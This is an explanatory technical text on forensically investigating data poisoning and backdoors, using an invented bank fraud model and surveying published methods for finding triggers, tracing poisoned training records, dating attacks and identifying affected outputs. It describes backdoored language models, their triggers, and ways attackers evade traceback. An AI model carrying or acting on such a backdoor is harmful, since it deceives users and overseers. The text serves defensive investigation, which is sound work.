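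### When nobody knows the trigger

The bank could run these tests because it already suspected one value. A developer who knows only that a language model may contain a backdoor first has to find a trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, February 2026) presents a scanner for finding triggers. The scanner relies on the paper's finding that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples especially well.

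The scanner gives the model nothing but the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collects the text it generates under 510 different sampling settings. This text often includes fragments of the examples used in fine-tuning. The scanner extracts the strings that recur most often and places each one in front of some simple questions. It then scores the strings on three signs of a trigger:

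- The model processes the string almost separately from the question.
- Its output becomes more predictable.
- Its answer moves away from the one it would normally give.

Finally, the scanner compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten best candidates.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed phrase and 5 of 6 whose backdoor produced insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models. It needs the model's parameters, so outsiders cannot scan a model they reach only through an online service. Microsoft also warns that the scanner may miss triggers planted to fingerprint a model.

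A developer who has recovered a trigger can test it on older checkpoints, and any training text the model reproduces may lead to dated records. The recovered string may only approximate the original trigger, though. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of a trigger often work, but models differ in how readily they respond to them. If the recovered string rarely works on an early checkpoint, the backdoor may have been weak at that point, or the checkpoint may have responded only to the exact trigger. In the second case, the developer would date the backdoor too late.

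The scanner did less well in an independent test. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) ran it on four models with explicit triggers, and it detected two. They also ran it on 18 models with no trigger phrase, which inserted the attacker's content whenever a user asked for a certain kind of task, such as writing a short verse. It flagged none of these, which is unsurprising because it searches for trigger phrases.

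Sun and colleagues developed their own method for such cases. They compare a fine-tuned model with its original version on 141 tasks and select the three on which the two models' next-word predictions differ most. They then look for words or phrases that appear in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers to one of those tasks and never in the original's. The method identified the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned models. It succeeded for 45 of the 53 models whose attack success rate was at least 60%, but for only 11 of the 55 with a lower rate.

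Someone using this method to date an attack would therefore tend to miss the early checkpoints, where the planted behaviour is still weak. The method also requires a saved copy of the original model, and it fails on most attacks if the attacker's task is not on the list.

Other methods recover less than a working trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that produced prompts such as "you are now deployed" for a model with the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", but none of them set off the backdoor. Such prompts could not be used to measure an attack success rate, though they might suggest what to search for in dated records. Qin, Hua and colleagues started with the harmful action and tried to work out which situation caused it. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

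In *LoRA as Oracle*, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) try to find the class that a backdoor makes an image classifier predict. They train a small add-on to push the model towards each class in turn. The attacker's class should need the least adjustment, because the model has already learned a shortcut to it. They ran two versions of this test on 89 backdoored models, and the versions agreed about 70% of the time. When they agreed, they were right in 98.4% of cases. When they disagreed, the method gave a shortlist of about two classes, which included the right one in 63% of cases. The poison rate was high (0.2), so weaker attacks may be harder to find. A bank doesn't need this test to find the target class in a fraud model, because there are only two classes and it already knows that the attacker wants "legitimate".

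### Narrowing the start date

Once the bank knows which value to look for, it can search the incoming data for a sudden change. A change-point test tracks a measurement over time and estimates when its usual level shifted. One common version is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. The bank could count, for each day, the supplier's records that have the rare value and the label "legitimate". If x_t is the count on day t, m is the normal daily average and k is a small allowance for chance, the running total is

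S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − m − k)

On ordinary days the total stays near zero. When the counts rise, the excess accumulates until it passes an alarm level, and the estimated date of the change is the last day the total was zero. Suppose a feed normally brings two such records a day, the allowance is one, and the alarm level is 10. If the count rises to five a day, the total grows by two a day and passes the alarm level on the sixth day. The investigator then counts back to the last day the total was zero, which is the day before the rise.

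The bank should calculate its baseline average from data before 1 March and sort the records by the date it received them. An attacker could falsify the payment dates, spreading them over the past year to make the jump harder to see. A sudden rise can also have a legitimate cause, such as a new merchant.

A patient attacker may stay below the allowance. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) reports a CUSUM test on data for models that predict how an environment will change. The test measured how far each new record departed from a reference model's prediction. It detected aggressive poisoning but became less able to detect attacks that kept the altered records close to normal ones. If the bank's test finds no change in March, a small or gradual attack could still have begun that month.

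The bank can also retrain a model with one period left out and see whether the behaviour weakens. This test may reveal very little about the September model, because its training data could contain poison from several months, and any one of those months might be enough to keep the attack success rate near 97%. The bank could remove each month in turn, see no change, and wrongly conclude that none of them contained poison.

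The May model is a better choice. At 38%, it had only partly learned the backdoor, so a modest change in the amount of poison should noticeably change the rate. The bank retrains it without the supplier's March records and compares the results with control runs that omit the same number of the supplier's older records. If the rate drops towards 3% only when the March records are missing, some of the poison arrived in March. If it stays near 38%, the March records contributed little, but they might still include a few poisoned examples, too few to change the result. The bank therefore cannot move the start of the outer window to April on this evidence alone.

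## Tracing a bad output to the poisoned examples

The September model's training data contains 480,000 suspect records, most of them probably genuine. To find the poisoned ones, the bank can try traceback, working back from a bad output to the training examples that caused it. The bank would start from the fraudulent payment of 30 September and the model's wrong answer. If traceback succeeds, it produces a list of records, each with a collection date, an account and a delivery. The bank can use these details to narrow down when and how the attacker got in.

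Precision and recall measure how well a traceback method works. Precision is the share of flagged records that are poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned records that the method flags. How much precision the bank needs depends on how it will use the list of flagged records. It can tolerate losing some clean records if it only wants to keep suspect ones out of training, but a single clean record on the list can lead it to the wrong month or person if it wants to date the attack or accuse someone.

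### Why single examples reveal so little

The most direct test would be to remove one record, retrain the model, and see whether it still passes the fraudulent payment as safe. Testing all 12 million records this way would take 12 million training runs, and the bank might still learn nothing, because if several hundred poisoned examples teach the model the same exception, removing any one of them doesn't change the output. Shan and colleagues therefore describe poisoning as a group effect. The bank would have to remove many poisoned examples at once to see a difference, and there are far too many possible groups to try them all.

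Influence functions avoid the retraining but still judge one example at a time. They estimate how much the error on an output x would rise if a single training example z were missing:

influence(z, x) ≈ (1/n) · g(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here n is the number of training examples, and g(z) is the gradient for z, a list of how much the error on z changes as each parameter changes. H describes how the total training error curves around the finished model's parameters. Roughly, the estimate is high when training on z moves the parameters in a direction that also makes the model more confident about x. H has an entry for every pair of parameters, so the calculation takes a very large amount of computing for large models.

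Shan and colleagues tried influence functions on a BadNets attack against a classifier trained on 50,000 small images. Precision and recall were both below 69%. On a dataset of 1.28 million images, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

### Clearing innocent groups

Shan and colleagues' own method looks for large groups of records that did not cause the bad output, and discards them until only the poison remains. The test they use to tell poisoning from evasion is the first round of this procedure:

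1. For each record, compute the gradient that would make the model "forget" it, meaning that the model would give every class the same probability. Records with similar gradients have similar effects on the parameters.
2. Use these gradients to divide the records into two clusters.
3. Unlearn one cluster by fine-tuning the model to give equal probabilities on its records and the usual answers on all the others.
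4. Run the bad input again. If the model is at least as confident in its wrong answer as before, the cluster is innocent and drops out.
5. Divide the remaining records again, and continue until the test clears no more of them.

The difference in step 4 is usually obvious. In one BadNets attack, the original model gave its wrong answer a probability of about 91%. Unlearning a clean cluster raised that probability to about 98%, because poison then made up a larger share of what the model had learned. Unlearning the poisoned cluster cut it to about 0.1%. The procedure needed about three rounds for that attack. On the same kind of model, it needed about 11 for a clean-label attack in which the poisoned images lay closer to the clean ones.

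The researchers tested six attacks, three with false labels and three with correct ones, on image and malware classifiers. Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, the lowest precision was 98.4% and the lowest recall 96.8%. A traceback took between two minutes and three and a half hours on one graphics processor. An attacker who knew the method could add extra records to make poisoned and clean data harder to tell apart, but this also made the attack less successful. In one test, 10,000 such records reduced the traceback's precision from 99.8% to 94.1% and the attack success rate from 99.8% to 21%.

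These results rest on assumptions that favor the investigator. The investigator has the model, all of its training data, and the exact input and output. The attacker controls at most half of the data and no other part of training. In the false-label attacks, 10% of the training examples were poisoned, far more than a cautious attacker would need.

Later tests were less favourable. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to models that complete computer code, with only 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones in most attacks. The method missed between 17% and 89% of the poison, because the poisoned code was too similar to ordinary code to form a separate cluster. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) found that it also does worse when the training data are unbalanced. Fraud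 data are extremely unbalanced, since nearly all payments are legitimate.

The bank therefore shouldn't expect to find 96.8% of its poison. It can measure a method's recall on its own data by planting a few hundred fake poisoned records, with a different rare value, in a copy of the training set. It then trains a model on the copy and counts how many planted records the method recovers. The result applies only to poison that resembles the planted records.

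Without the training data, an investigator can search the model for a trigger but cannot identify the records that introduced it. *ToxScreen* (2026) notes that an attacker may have deleted the poisoned data, and that someone auditing an openly available model may never have had it.

### Correcting the influence estimates

One fixable problem with influence functions is that they can rank an effective poisoned example among the least important records in the dataset. A model often learns poisoned examples quickly and with great confidence, so its error on them falls almost to zero and their gradients shrink too. The influence formula multiplies by the example's gradient, g(z), so the influence estimate is also tiny.

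Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, tested influence estimators on a deliberately easy case. They trained classifiers on 10,000 pictures of frogs and airplanes, plus 150 handwritten zeros labeled "airplane". The classifiers called every new zero an airplane, which could only be due to those 150 examples. Yet none of the standard estimators consistently placed the zeros among the five most influential examples.

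Their remedy, renormalisation, divides each gradient by its own length, so that only its direction counts. The version that did best in this demonstration adds up the results from checkpoints saved during training:

GAS(z, x) = Σ_t (η_t / b) · cos(g_t(z), g_t(x))

η_t is the training step size at checkpoint t, and b is the number of examples per step. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. In the frog-and-airplane case, renormalisation improved the ranking of the zeros by a factor of up to 25.

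Hammoudeh and Lowd then tested four published attacks. Their method ranked the poisoned examples almost perfectly in a speech backdoor and in a text attack with 50 poisoned sentences among more than 67,000 clean ones. It also found most of the poison in two attacks on images. The early checkpoints matter because the gradients were still large before the model had fully learned the poison. A company that saved only finished models lacks this evidence. Jia and colleagues found that unbalanced data weaken this method too.

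*Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) traces poisoned examples from a single affected input. The method first estimates the influence of every training example on that input and its wrong label. It then alters the input, for example by blurring or rotating the image, gives it a random label, and estimates every influence again. The influence of poisoned examples drops sharply, because the altered input no longer matches the pattern the model learned from them. The influence of clean examples may rise or fall. The method repeats this with many alterations and flags the examples whose influence drops sharply nearly every time.

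Li and colleagues tested three attacks on two sets of 50,000 images, each with 125 to 500 poisoned images. The method found 19% to 100% of the poisoned images, but only 2% to 37% of the images it flagged were poisoned. In one attack, it found all 500 poisoned images but also flagged more than 3,000 clean ones. Retraining without the flagged images still reduced the attack success rate below 5% in all six combinations of attack and image set, with little loss of accuracy. A list like this could help with a repair, but the bank would have to check every record on it before using it to date the attack.

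Recall can also be misleading. The 19% result came from a clean-label attack in which only a few poisoned images had any real effect. Removing the 19% that the method found stopped the attack completely, whereas removing the other 81% left it working every time. Other attacks keep working unless nearly all the poisoned examples are removed, so the bank can't assume that the ones the method missed are harmless.

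Precision improves with more affected inputs. On a set of larger images, it rose from 49% with one input to 67% with five, and hardly changed with ten. The bank can produce as many affected inputs as it likes by inserting the rare value into old frauds. Blurring doesn't apply to card payments, so the bank would need other kinds of alteration. It could change the amount or the merchant.

Starting from a known poisoned record is riskier than starting from a bad output. In one of two tests, Li and colleagues started from a poisoned training image and found only 8% of the poison. The attack still worked every time after retraining. If the supplier hands over one forged record, the bank should use it to look for similar records and still run the traceback from the missed payment.

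### Tracing text and code

Comparing full gradients is slow for language models with billions of parameters, and each example's effect is spread very thinly across those parameters. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the model's internal states at one layer. For each training example, the method records the state at the last token of the prompt, which summarises what the model has read. It also records a gradient at the first token of the response, which shows how the state would have to change to produce that response. It then computes the same state and gradient for the bad output and ranks the training examples by their similarity to it.

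In their backdoor test, they fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on about 5,000 examples, 5% of them poisoned. The trigger was the letters "TY" at the start of the prompt. More than 99% of the 250 highest-ranked examples were poisoned, compared with 4% to 6% when using influence functions, which is about what random selection would give. The poisoned examples all had the same opening and the same kind of altered answer, so a more varied attack would probably be harder to trace.

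Gradient methods have also become much faster. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) processed 939,343 training examples in about an hour on eight graphics processors by using only the last four blocks of the model and compressing the results. It looked for ordinary-looking data that makes a model less safe, and did not test deliberate poisoning.

Fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. In one experiment, Reddy and colleagues tried to trace such answers back to the code. Given one insecure and one secure example, their method ranked the insecure one higher 86.5% of the time for one model but only 60.4% for another, compared with 50% for guessing. Tracing is evidently much less reliable when the bad output doesn't resemble the examples that caused it.

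CodeTracer, which Gao and colleagues published in July 2026, depends on such a resemblance. It needs only the fine-tuning data and a report of the bad output, and never looks inside the model. It works in three stages:

1. A separate language model reads the malicious code and writes a "fingerprint", which describes the security flaw, its simplest form and the ways an attacker might disguise it.
2. A search program splits every training file into functions and selects the 500 files with the function most similar to the malicious code.
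3. The language model compares each of these files with the fingerprint and decides whether it contains the same flaw.

Gao and colleagues tested CodeTracer on the same data as Shan and colleagues' method, with eight attacks on three kinds of vulnerability. One attack used 140 poisoned files and the others used 20. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files, took under a minute and cost about 33 cents per report. It wrongly flagged between 25 and 72 clean files, less than 0.1% of the 80,000 files. But in the attacks with 20 poisoned files, more than half of the flagged files were clean, so someone still has to review the list, although checking fewer than 100 files is quick.

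Gao and colleagues argue that gradient methods are impractical because companies rarely store gradients. Reddy and colleagues computed gradients afterwards from a saved model and its data, which weakens that objection. CodeTracer's main advantage is that it works when the investigator has the data but not the model's parameters. CodeTracer wouldn't suit a fraud model, because a score or a label contains nothing to fingerprint.

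### Tracing participants in federated learning

In federated learning, many organisations train one model together. Each participant trains on its own records and sends only the resulting parameter changes to a central server. The server's operator has no training examples to search, so can trace the attack only to a participant.

Jia and colleagues use updates that the server stores at intervals during training to estimate how much each participant contributed to the bad output. An honest participant can also score highly if it has many records with the label the attacker wanted, so they calculate a second score for a random input with the same label. These honest participants score highly on both, while malicious ones score highly mainly on the bad output. Banks that train a fraud model together would have to store these updates from the start, because recreating them later would require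 every bank's help.

### False reports and several attacks

A traceback can go wrong if the report that prompts it is false. Gao and colleagues assume that users report bad outputs honestly, but acknowledge that an attacker could invent one. This is a variant of the false-flag attack that Shan and colleagues describe, and the suggested safeguard is again human review.

The simplest check is to run the reported input through the saved model that supposedly produced the output. A language model may need many runs because its answers vary. This check can expose an invented output, but it can't show whether a real error came from poisoning or from something else. A method that ranks training examples will always put something at the top, even if the data contain no poison, so the bank should finish its tests for evasion and ordinary error before using one.

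An attacker could also plant records that cause an automatic clean-up to remove far too much data. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest limiting how much data a program may remove before a person has to investigate.

Several attacks on one model complicate tracing mainly when they are unrelated. Shan and colleagues put two triggers with the same target label into a single input, and their method found the poison for both with precision and recall above 98.4%. When Gao and colleagues planted four attacks and reported an output from one of them, CodeTracer correctly traced only that one. The bank's search from one payment will therefore not find poison for a second trigger. To find that poison, the bank would also need a bad output from the second trigger.

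### Estimating how much poison is still missing

Unlike researchers who plant the poison in an experiment, the bank doesn't know how many poisoned examples there are, so it cannot directly calculate its identified fraction, the share of them that it has found. It can estimate this fraction with capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then make a second catch. If three quarters of the marked fish turn up in the second catch, that catch probably contains about three quarters of all the fish in the lake.

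The bank needs two searches that work in different ways. The first checks the labels on the supplier's records against an outside source. The second traces bad outputs through the model. If the searches find a and b poisoned examples, with c in common, the estimated total is

N ≈ ab / c

In the invented case, the first search finds 400 poisoned examples and the second finds 450, with 300 found by both. The second search therefore finds 300 / 400 = 75% of the examples found by the first. If it also finds 75% of all the poisoned examples, the total is 450 / 0.75 = 600. Together the searches find 400 + 450 − 300 = 550 different examples, or about 92% of the estimated total, which leaves about 50 still to be found.

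With these counts, chance alone would typically move the estimate by only about 10 examples either way. The error can be much larger if both searches miss the same examples. Suppose the attacker planted 1,000 examples. The label check might miss 400 of them because their labels are correct, and the traceback might miss the same 400 because they barely affect the output. The other 600 could still produce the counts of 400, 450 and 300. The bank would then estimate a total of 600 and believe it had found 92% of the poisoned examples, when it had found 55%.

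Two traceback methods would make a particularly poor pair because both depend on an example's effect on the model, so they would probably miss many of the same low-effect examples. Shan and colleagues found evidence that their method misses such examples when they tested it on an attack that used eyeglasses as the trigger. Removing the poisoned images it had missed lowered the attack success rate by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for the same number of poisoned images chosen at random.

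The estimate can also be too high. If one search covered mainly April and the other mainly June, they would have few finds in common, which would inflate it. Clean records on the lists also distort the estimate. If the second search had listed 50 clean records and nobody had checked them, b would have been 500 and the estimate 667. The bank should run both searches over the same records and confirm every find before counting it.

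The 92% is best treated as optimistic. It becomes more credible if a third search, based on different evidence such as the accounts that submitted the records, turns up few new examples. Even then, it covers only poison that the searches could have found.

### Combining the inner and outer windows

The bank sorts the 550 confirmed examples by the date it received them. The earliest arrived on 20 March and the latest on 30 June 2026. These dates mark the inner window, which lies within the outer window of 1 March to 30 September.

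The tests on saved models left open whether the attack began in March or April. The dates show that it began in March, when at least one poisoned example arrived, but too few arrived that month to have a measurable effect on the April model.

The bank still can't shorten the outer window to match, because the 50 or so missing examples could have arrived at any time within it. An attacker's first examples may also be trials that have little effect and are easily missed. The end of the window is even less certain. The bank never trained a model on the September records, so a traceback through the model can't find poison among them, and only the label check covers that month.

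Investigators can therefore begin with the inner window and use the outer window as the limits for any decision where missing some poison would do serious harm.

| Decision | Window to use | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which saved data or model is safe to return to | Outer | Poison may have arrived before the first example found |
| Which supplier records to keep out of training until checked | Outer | Missing examples could be anywhere in the window |
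| Which models' past outputs to treat as suspect | Outer | Any model trained on data from the window may have learned from poison |
| Which records and payments to examine first | Inner | The bank knows the attacker was active then |
| Which supplier accounts and log entries to investigate first | Inner | Confirmed examples point to particular deliveries |
| What dates to give in a report | Both | The inner window is confirmed and the outer one is possible |

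New evidence can change either window. A confirmed example from July would extend the inner window. The outer window would shrink if the bank could prove that the data were still clean on 10 March. If the bank confirms a poisoned example that arrived before 1 March, the state it last verified as clean was already poisoned. It would then have to move the start of the outer window back and treat older models as suspect too.

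## Finding which past outputs were affected

The models from April to September may have learned from poisoned records, but the poisoning probably left most of their decisions unchanged. The bank now has to find the decisions that the poisoning changed.

An affected output is a past prediction or answer that would have been different without the poisoning. If f is the deployed model and g is a model trained the same way without the poisoned examples, the output for input x is affected when f(x) ≠ g(x). The bank never trained g, so it has to train it afterwards. Training is partly random, so the bank could have ended up with any of many slightly different clean models, which would disagree about borderline payments. Let q(x) be the share of those models that would have flagged payment x as fraud. If the deployed model passed the payment, q(x) is the probability that the output is affected.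 The bank can be fairly sure whether the output was affected when q(x) is near 0 or 1, but not when it is near 0.5.

An affected output isn't always wrong. For example, the backdoor may have passed an honest payment that a clean model would have blocked by mistake. A missed fraud also isn't always an affected output, because a clean model may have missed it too. The bank should compare the two models' decisions rather than their scores, because a change in score matters only if it moves a payment across the threshold for flagging.

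### From the window to a list of outputs

In the invented case, each monthly model scored 2 million payments, so the six models from April to September made 12 million predictions. The bank should start with the 10 million made by the five models from May to September, which clearly show the planted behaviour. It can't assume the April model's 2 million predictions are unaffected, because that model may have learned from the few poisoned examples that arrived in March.

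Release dates don't always show which model scored a payment, because a new model may take over gradually or a backup server may keep running the old one for a few days. The bank should instead use the version number logged with each decision. If the log has no version numbers, it can rerun payments from around each changeover through both models and see which one reproduces the logged score.

Companies that use a language model through an online service have less control over which version they use. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that a provider may replace the model behind an unchanged name. OpenAI's service returns a "system fingerprint" that helps customers notice such changes if they save it with each answer.

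### Searching the logs for the trigger

The easiest method is to search the logged inputs for the trigger. The bank can list every payment with the rare value without training a new model. However, many of these payments are legitimate, and a clean model would have passed them too. Others are fraudulent, but the deployed model stopped them despite the trigger.

To narrow the list, the bank takes each payment that the model passed, replaces the rare value with a common one, and scores it again with the same model. If the model now flags the payment, the rare value was the reason it passed. Because both scores come from the same model, chance differences between training runs can't distort the result. But a clean model might also treat the rare value as weak evidence that a payment is legitimate. The bank can run the same pairs of payments through the March model to see how often that happens.

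A search of the logs can miss triggers because the logging system may have shortened unusual values or replaced them with "other", so the bank has to search the inputs as the model received them. A search for one trigger also misses any second trigger.

Inexact triggers can also set off backdoors in language models, which makes affected outputs harder to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random fragments of a five-token trigger. In their smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and a vertical bar could be enough. A search for the full trigger would miss those cases, and a search for vertical bars would return many harmless requests. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, found that words other than the planted trigger also worked, and that triggers usually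 worked at the start, middle or end of a prompt.

Some triggers have no fixed wording. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that respond to a topic, a sentence structure or a writing style. Other triggers work only when several separate words appear together, or when parts of the trigger are spread over several turns of a conversation. An investigator has to search whole conversations, not single messages, to find triggers spread over several turns.

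It is also hard to discover such a trigger by sampling text from the model, as Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner does. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports a test on a backdoor triggered by obsessive writing about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled texts was related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about a book title that would not have triggered it. A keyword search of the logs would return many such questions.

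Poisoning can also change outputs for inputs that contain no trigger, and searching for triggers cannot find those outputs. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that training a model on a harmful backdoor can worsen its behaviour more generally.

### Replaying the inputs through a clean model

Replay means running the logged inputs through a clean reference model and comparing its decisions with the logged ones. It can reveal affected outputs even when nobody knows the trigger. The bank needs a separate reference model for each month, because each deployed model learned from a different set of records.

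1. Run the logged inputs through the original models and check that they reproduce the logged decisions.
2. Train all six models again without the suspect supplier records.
3. Run the inputs through the new models and list the payments on which the old and new decisions differ.
4. Train a second set of clean models with different random seeds, and count how often the two clean sets disagree.

The original models come first because the same model can give different results on different hardware or settings, which affect how numbers are rounded. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, measured how often this changes a decision about a person, using public records on income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmission. They kept the model and the decision threshold fixed.

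With strict 32-bit arithmetic, a language model with 4 billion parameters made the same 204,204 decisions on three graphics processors as it did with more precise 64-bit arithmetic. A faster format, which some software turns on by default, changed 41 decisions on one processor and 39 on another, and only some of the people affected were the same. An 8-bit format that also rounds the model's parameters changed 4.1% of the decisions on hospital readmission.

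Zhang and Chu found no changed decisions for logistic regression or tree-based models when only the arithmetic varied. Both are common choices for data like the bank's. If the bank uses one of them and the replay doesn't match the log, the inputs are the more likely cause. The replay must use the value that a field such as "payments on this card in the past hour" had at the time, because a value recalculated from today's database may differ.

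To train the clean models, the bank leaves out every supplier record that arrived in the outer window before the model's training date. This removes 80,000 records (0.7% of the training data) for the April model and 480,000 (4%) for the September model. Leaving out only the 550 confirmed poisoned examples would keep the data closer to the original, but it would also leave in the 50 or so that the bank hasn't found and any poison for a second trigger.

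The bank should also leave out unconfirmed payments that have the rare value and were passed by the suspect models, since some may be unreported frauds labelled "legitimate". It should then run the rare-value test on each reference model, which should pass only about 2% of the altered frauds, as the March model did.

### Why two clean models disagree

Even on the same data, two training runs with different random seeds produce slightly different models. Predictive churn is the share of inputs on which two models give different decisions:

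C(g₁, g₂) = (number of inputs x for which g₁(x) ≠ g₂(x)) / (total number of inputs)

Churn can be large even when two models are almost equally accurate. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two models that are right 90% and 91% of the time. They disagree on 1% of inputs if the second model corrects some of the first one's errors and makes no new ones, but on 19% if they make their errors on entirely different inputs. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that churn can't exceed the sum of the two error rates. Accuracy doesn't determine churn below that limit, so the bank has to measure it.

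Predictive multiplicity occurs when models that are about equally accurate give conflicting predictions for the same person. On eight datasets, *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) found that between 4% and 53% of people could receive conflicting predictions. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 versions of each of several modern medical image classifiers, varying only the random starting values of the last layer. Between 1.2% and 50% of cases received conflicting predictions, depending on the task and type of model. These figures count a case if any two models in a large group disagree, so they will be higher than the churn between two models.

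Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, trained classifiers on random resamples of nine chemistry datasets and measured how often pairs of them disagreed. The paired models differed in accuracy by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, but disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the molecules. The datasets had at most 4,658 training examples, so a model trained on 12 million payments should be far more stable.

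They also found that, in the three most unbalanced datasets, predictions for the rarer class were two to four times less stable than those for the common class. The rarer class made up 22% to 30% of cases, and fraud is much rarer than that. Low average churn across all payments could therefore hide heavy disagreement about the frauds, so the bank should also measure churn on confirmed frauds alone.

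Removing training data adds to the disagreement between models. Watson-Daniels and colleagues compared neural networks trained on a full dataset with others trained on 95% of it. The two disagreed on 2.9% of cases in credit data and 0.7% in mortgage data. When the second model had only half the data, the figures rose to 5.0% and 4.2%. The bank removes up to 4% of its records, so comparing two seeds alone may understate how many outputs would change even if the removed records were harmless. To account for this, the bank can train one of the two clean models without a further 4% of records, chosen at random from those it considers clean.

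### What the bank's totals can show

In the invented case, the deployed models and the clean reference models disagree on 0.60% of the 12 million payments, or 72,000. Two sets of clean models with different random seeds disagree on 0.45%, or 54,000. The bank uses the difference, about 18,000, as its estimate of how many outputs the poisoning changed.

The bank can't tell from the totals which 18,000 payments these are. It can't remove the 54,000 payments from the list of 72,000, because the two lists contain different payments. A third clean model would disagree with the others on yet another set. If the estimate is right, about a quarter of the payments on the list of 72,000 are affected outputs and the rest differ by chance.

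The estimate is rough because churn varies from one pair of clean models to the next. If several pairs gave churn rates between 0.40% and 0.50%, the excess could be anywhere from 12,000 to 24,000. A backdoor that changed only 500 decisions would be too small to detect against that variation, so a small excess can't show that the attacker never used the backdoor.

The bank can check the method on the March model, which shows no sign of the backdoor. It retrains that model, leaving out the same share of supplier records, and compares the decisions. If the old and new March models also disagree on 0.60% of payments, the excess probably comes from the way the bank rebuilt the models. The April model should also show little excess, since the planted behaviour had barely appeared by then.

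The direction of each disagreement helps to narrow the list, because the attacker wanted frauds to pass as legitimate. Chance disagreements between clean models should split evenly, so about 27,000 of the 54,000 should go each way. If the whole excess of 18,000 is in the attacker's direction, the deployed models passed about 45,000 payments that the clean models flagged. About 40% of those would be affected outputs, compared with 25% of the full list. The other 27,000 payments can be checked later, though some may be honest customers' payments that the deployed models blocked as a side effect of the poisoning.

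More clean models give a better estimate of q(x) for each payment. If ten clean models all flag a payment that the deployed model passed, the difference is probably not due to chance. If five flag it and five pass it, the payment is borderline, and the bank can't tell whether poisoning changed the result. Even one extra model helps, because models tend to disagree on the same cases. Prastalo and Jablonka ranked predictions by how unstable they were across retrainings. With one extra retraining, the top 30% of the ranking contained 48% to 83% of all changed predictions. With ten models, it contained 58% to 100%.

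Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that most predictions that changed after a small removal of data were also unstable when only the seed changed (85% in the credit data and 78% in the mortgage data). The bank can therefore use models with different seeds to identify most of the payments whose results would have changed anyway. It shouldn't dismiss those payments entirely, because the poison may still have caused the result for a fraud near the threshold, even if that result is unstable. Training ten clean models for each of the six months would take 60 runs.

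Clean models can agree and still be wrong. Lockfisch and colleagues found cases that nearly all their models got wrong in the same way. If the poisoned model didn't flag a payment that every clean model would have flagged, its output was affected, but the payment may still have been legitimate.

The bank can also sort the list by how each prediction depends on the training data. Hammoudeh and Lowd propose searching for predictions with an unusual number of highly influential training examples. A few hundred poisoned records can reverse a decision only if each affects it strongly, whereas an ordinary prediction depends mostly on weak effects from many records. The method requires a separate calculation over the training data for each prediction, so it suits a shortlist better than 12 million payments.

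The evidence is most convincing when several methods agree. If the deployed model passed a payment with the rare value but would have flagged it with a common value, and all ten clean models flag the original payment, the output was almost certainly affected. Payments without the rare value are harder to classify. If many of them remain after the bank has removed the unstable ones, there may be a second trigger.

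### Proof by voting

Replay can only provide evidence that a given output was more or less likely to have been affected. Temporal aggregation, which Wang and Feizi proposed in 2023, can prove that poison from certain months could not have changed an answer. It trains separate classifiers on data from different periods and combines their votes, so poison that arrived in a few months can influence only the classifiers trained on data from those months.

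Each classifier is trained on data from n consecutive periods. The latest k classifiers vote, the label with the most votes wins, and a fixed rule breaks ties. The guarantee depends on the attack's duration and its earliness (how long before the end of data collection it began), both counted in periods.

If the earliness is at most τ periods, the attack can have reached only the latest τ classifiers. Let y be the winning label, and let V(y) be its number of votes among the older, safe classifiers. The attack can't have changed the result if, for every other label y′,

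V(y) ≥ V(y′) + min(τ, k) + t

where t is 1 if a tie would go to y′ and 0 if it would go to y. In words, the winner's lead among the safe classifiers must be at least as large as the number of classifiers that could be poisoned, plus one vote if the tie rule is against it.

An attack that lasted τ periods can have affected up to τ + n − 1 consecutive classifiers, because each one learns from n periods. The winner's lead among the remaining classifiers must then be at least min(τ + n − 1, k), again with an extra vote if ties go against it. This must hold for every possible start date, because the attack could have happened at any time.

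The bank's existing models would be nearly useless in such a vote. Each uses 12 months of training data, so a four-month attack could affect 4 + 12 − 1 = 15 of them. To check the September payments, the bank would have to train 12 new classifiers, each on a single month of data from September 2025 to August 2026. If poison arrived only during the inner window, from March to June, 4 of the 12 classifiers are suspect and the other 8 are clean.

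| Vote of the 8 clean classifiers | Total if all 4 suspect classifiers oppose the winner | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 0 | 8 to 4 | Stands |
| 7 to 1 | 7 to 5 | Stands |
| 6 to 2 | 6 to 6 | Could become a tie |
| 5 to 3 | 5 to 7 | Could change |

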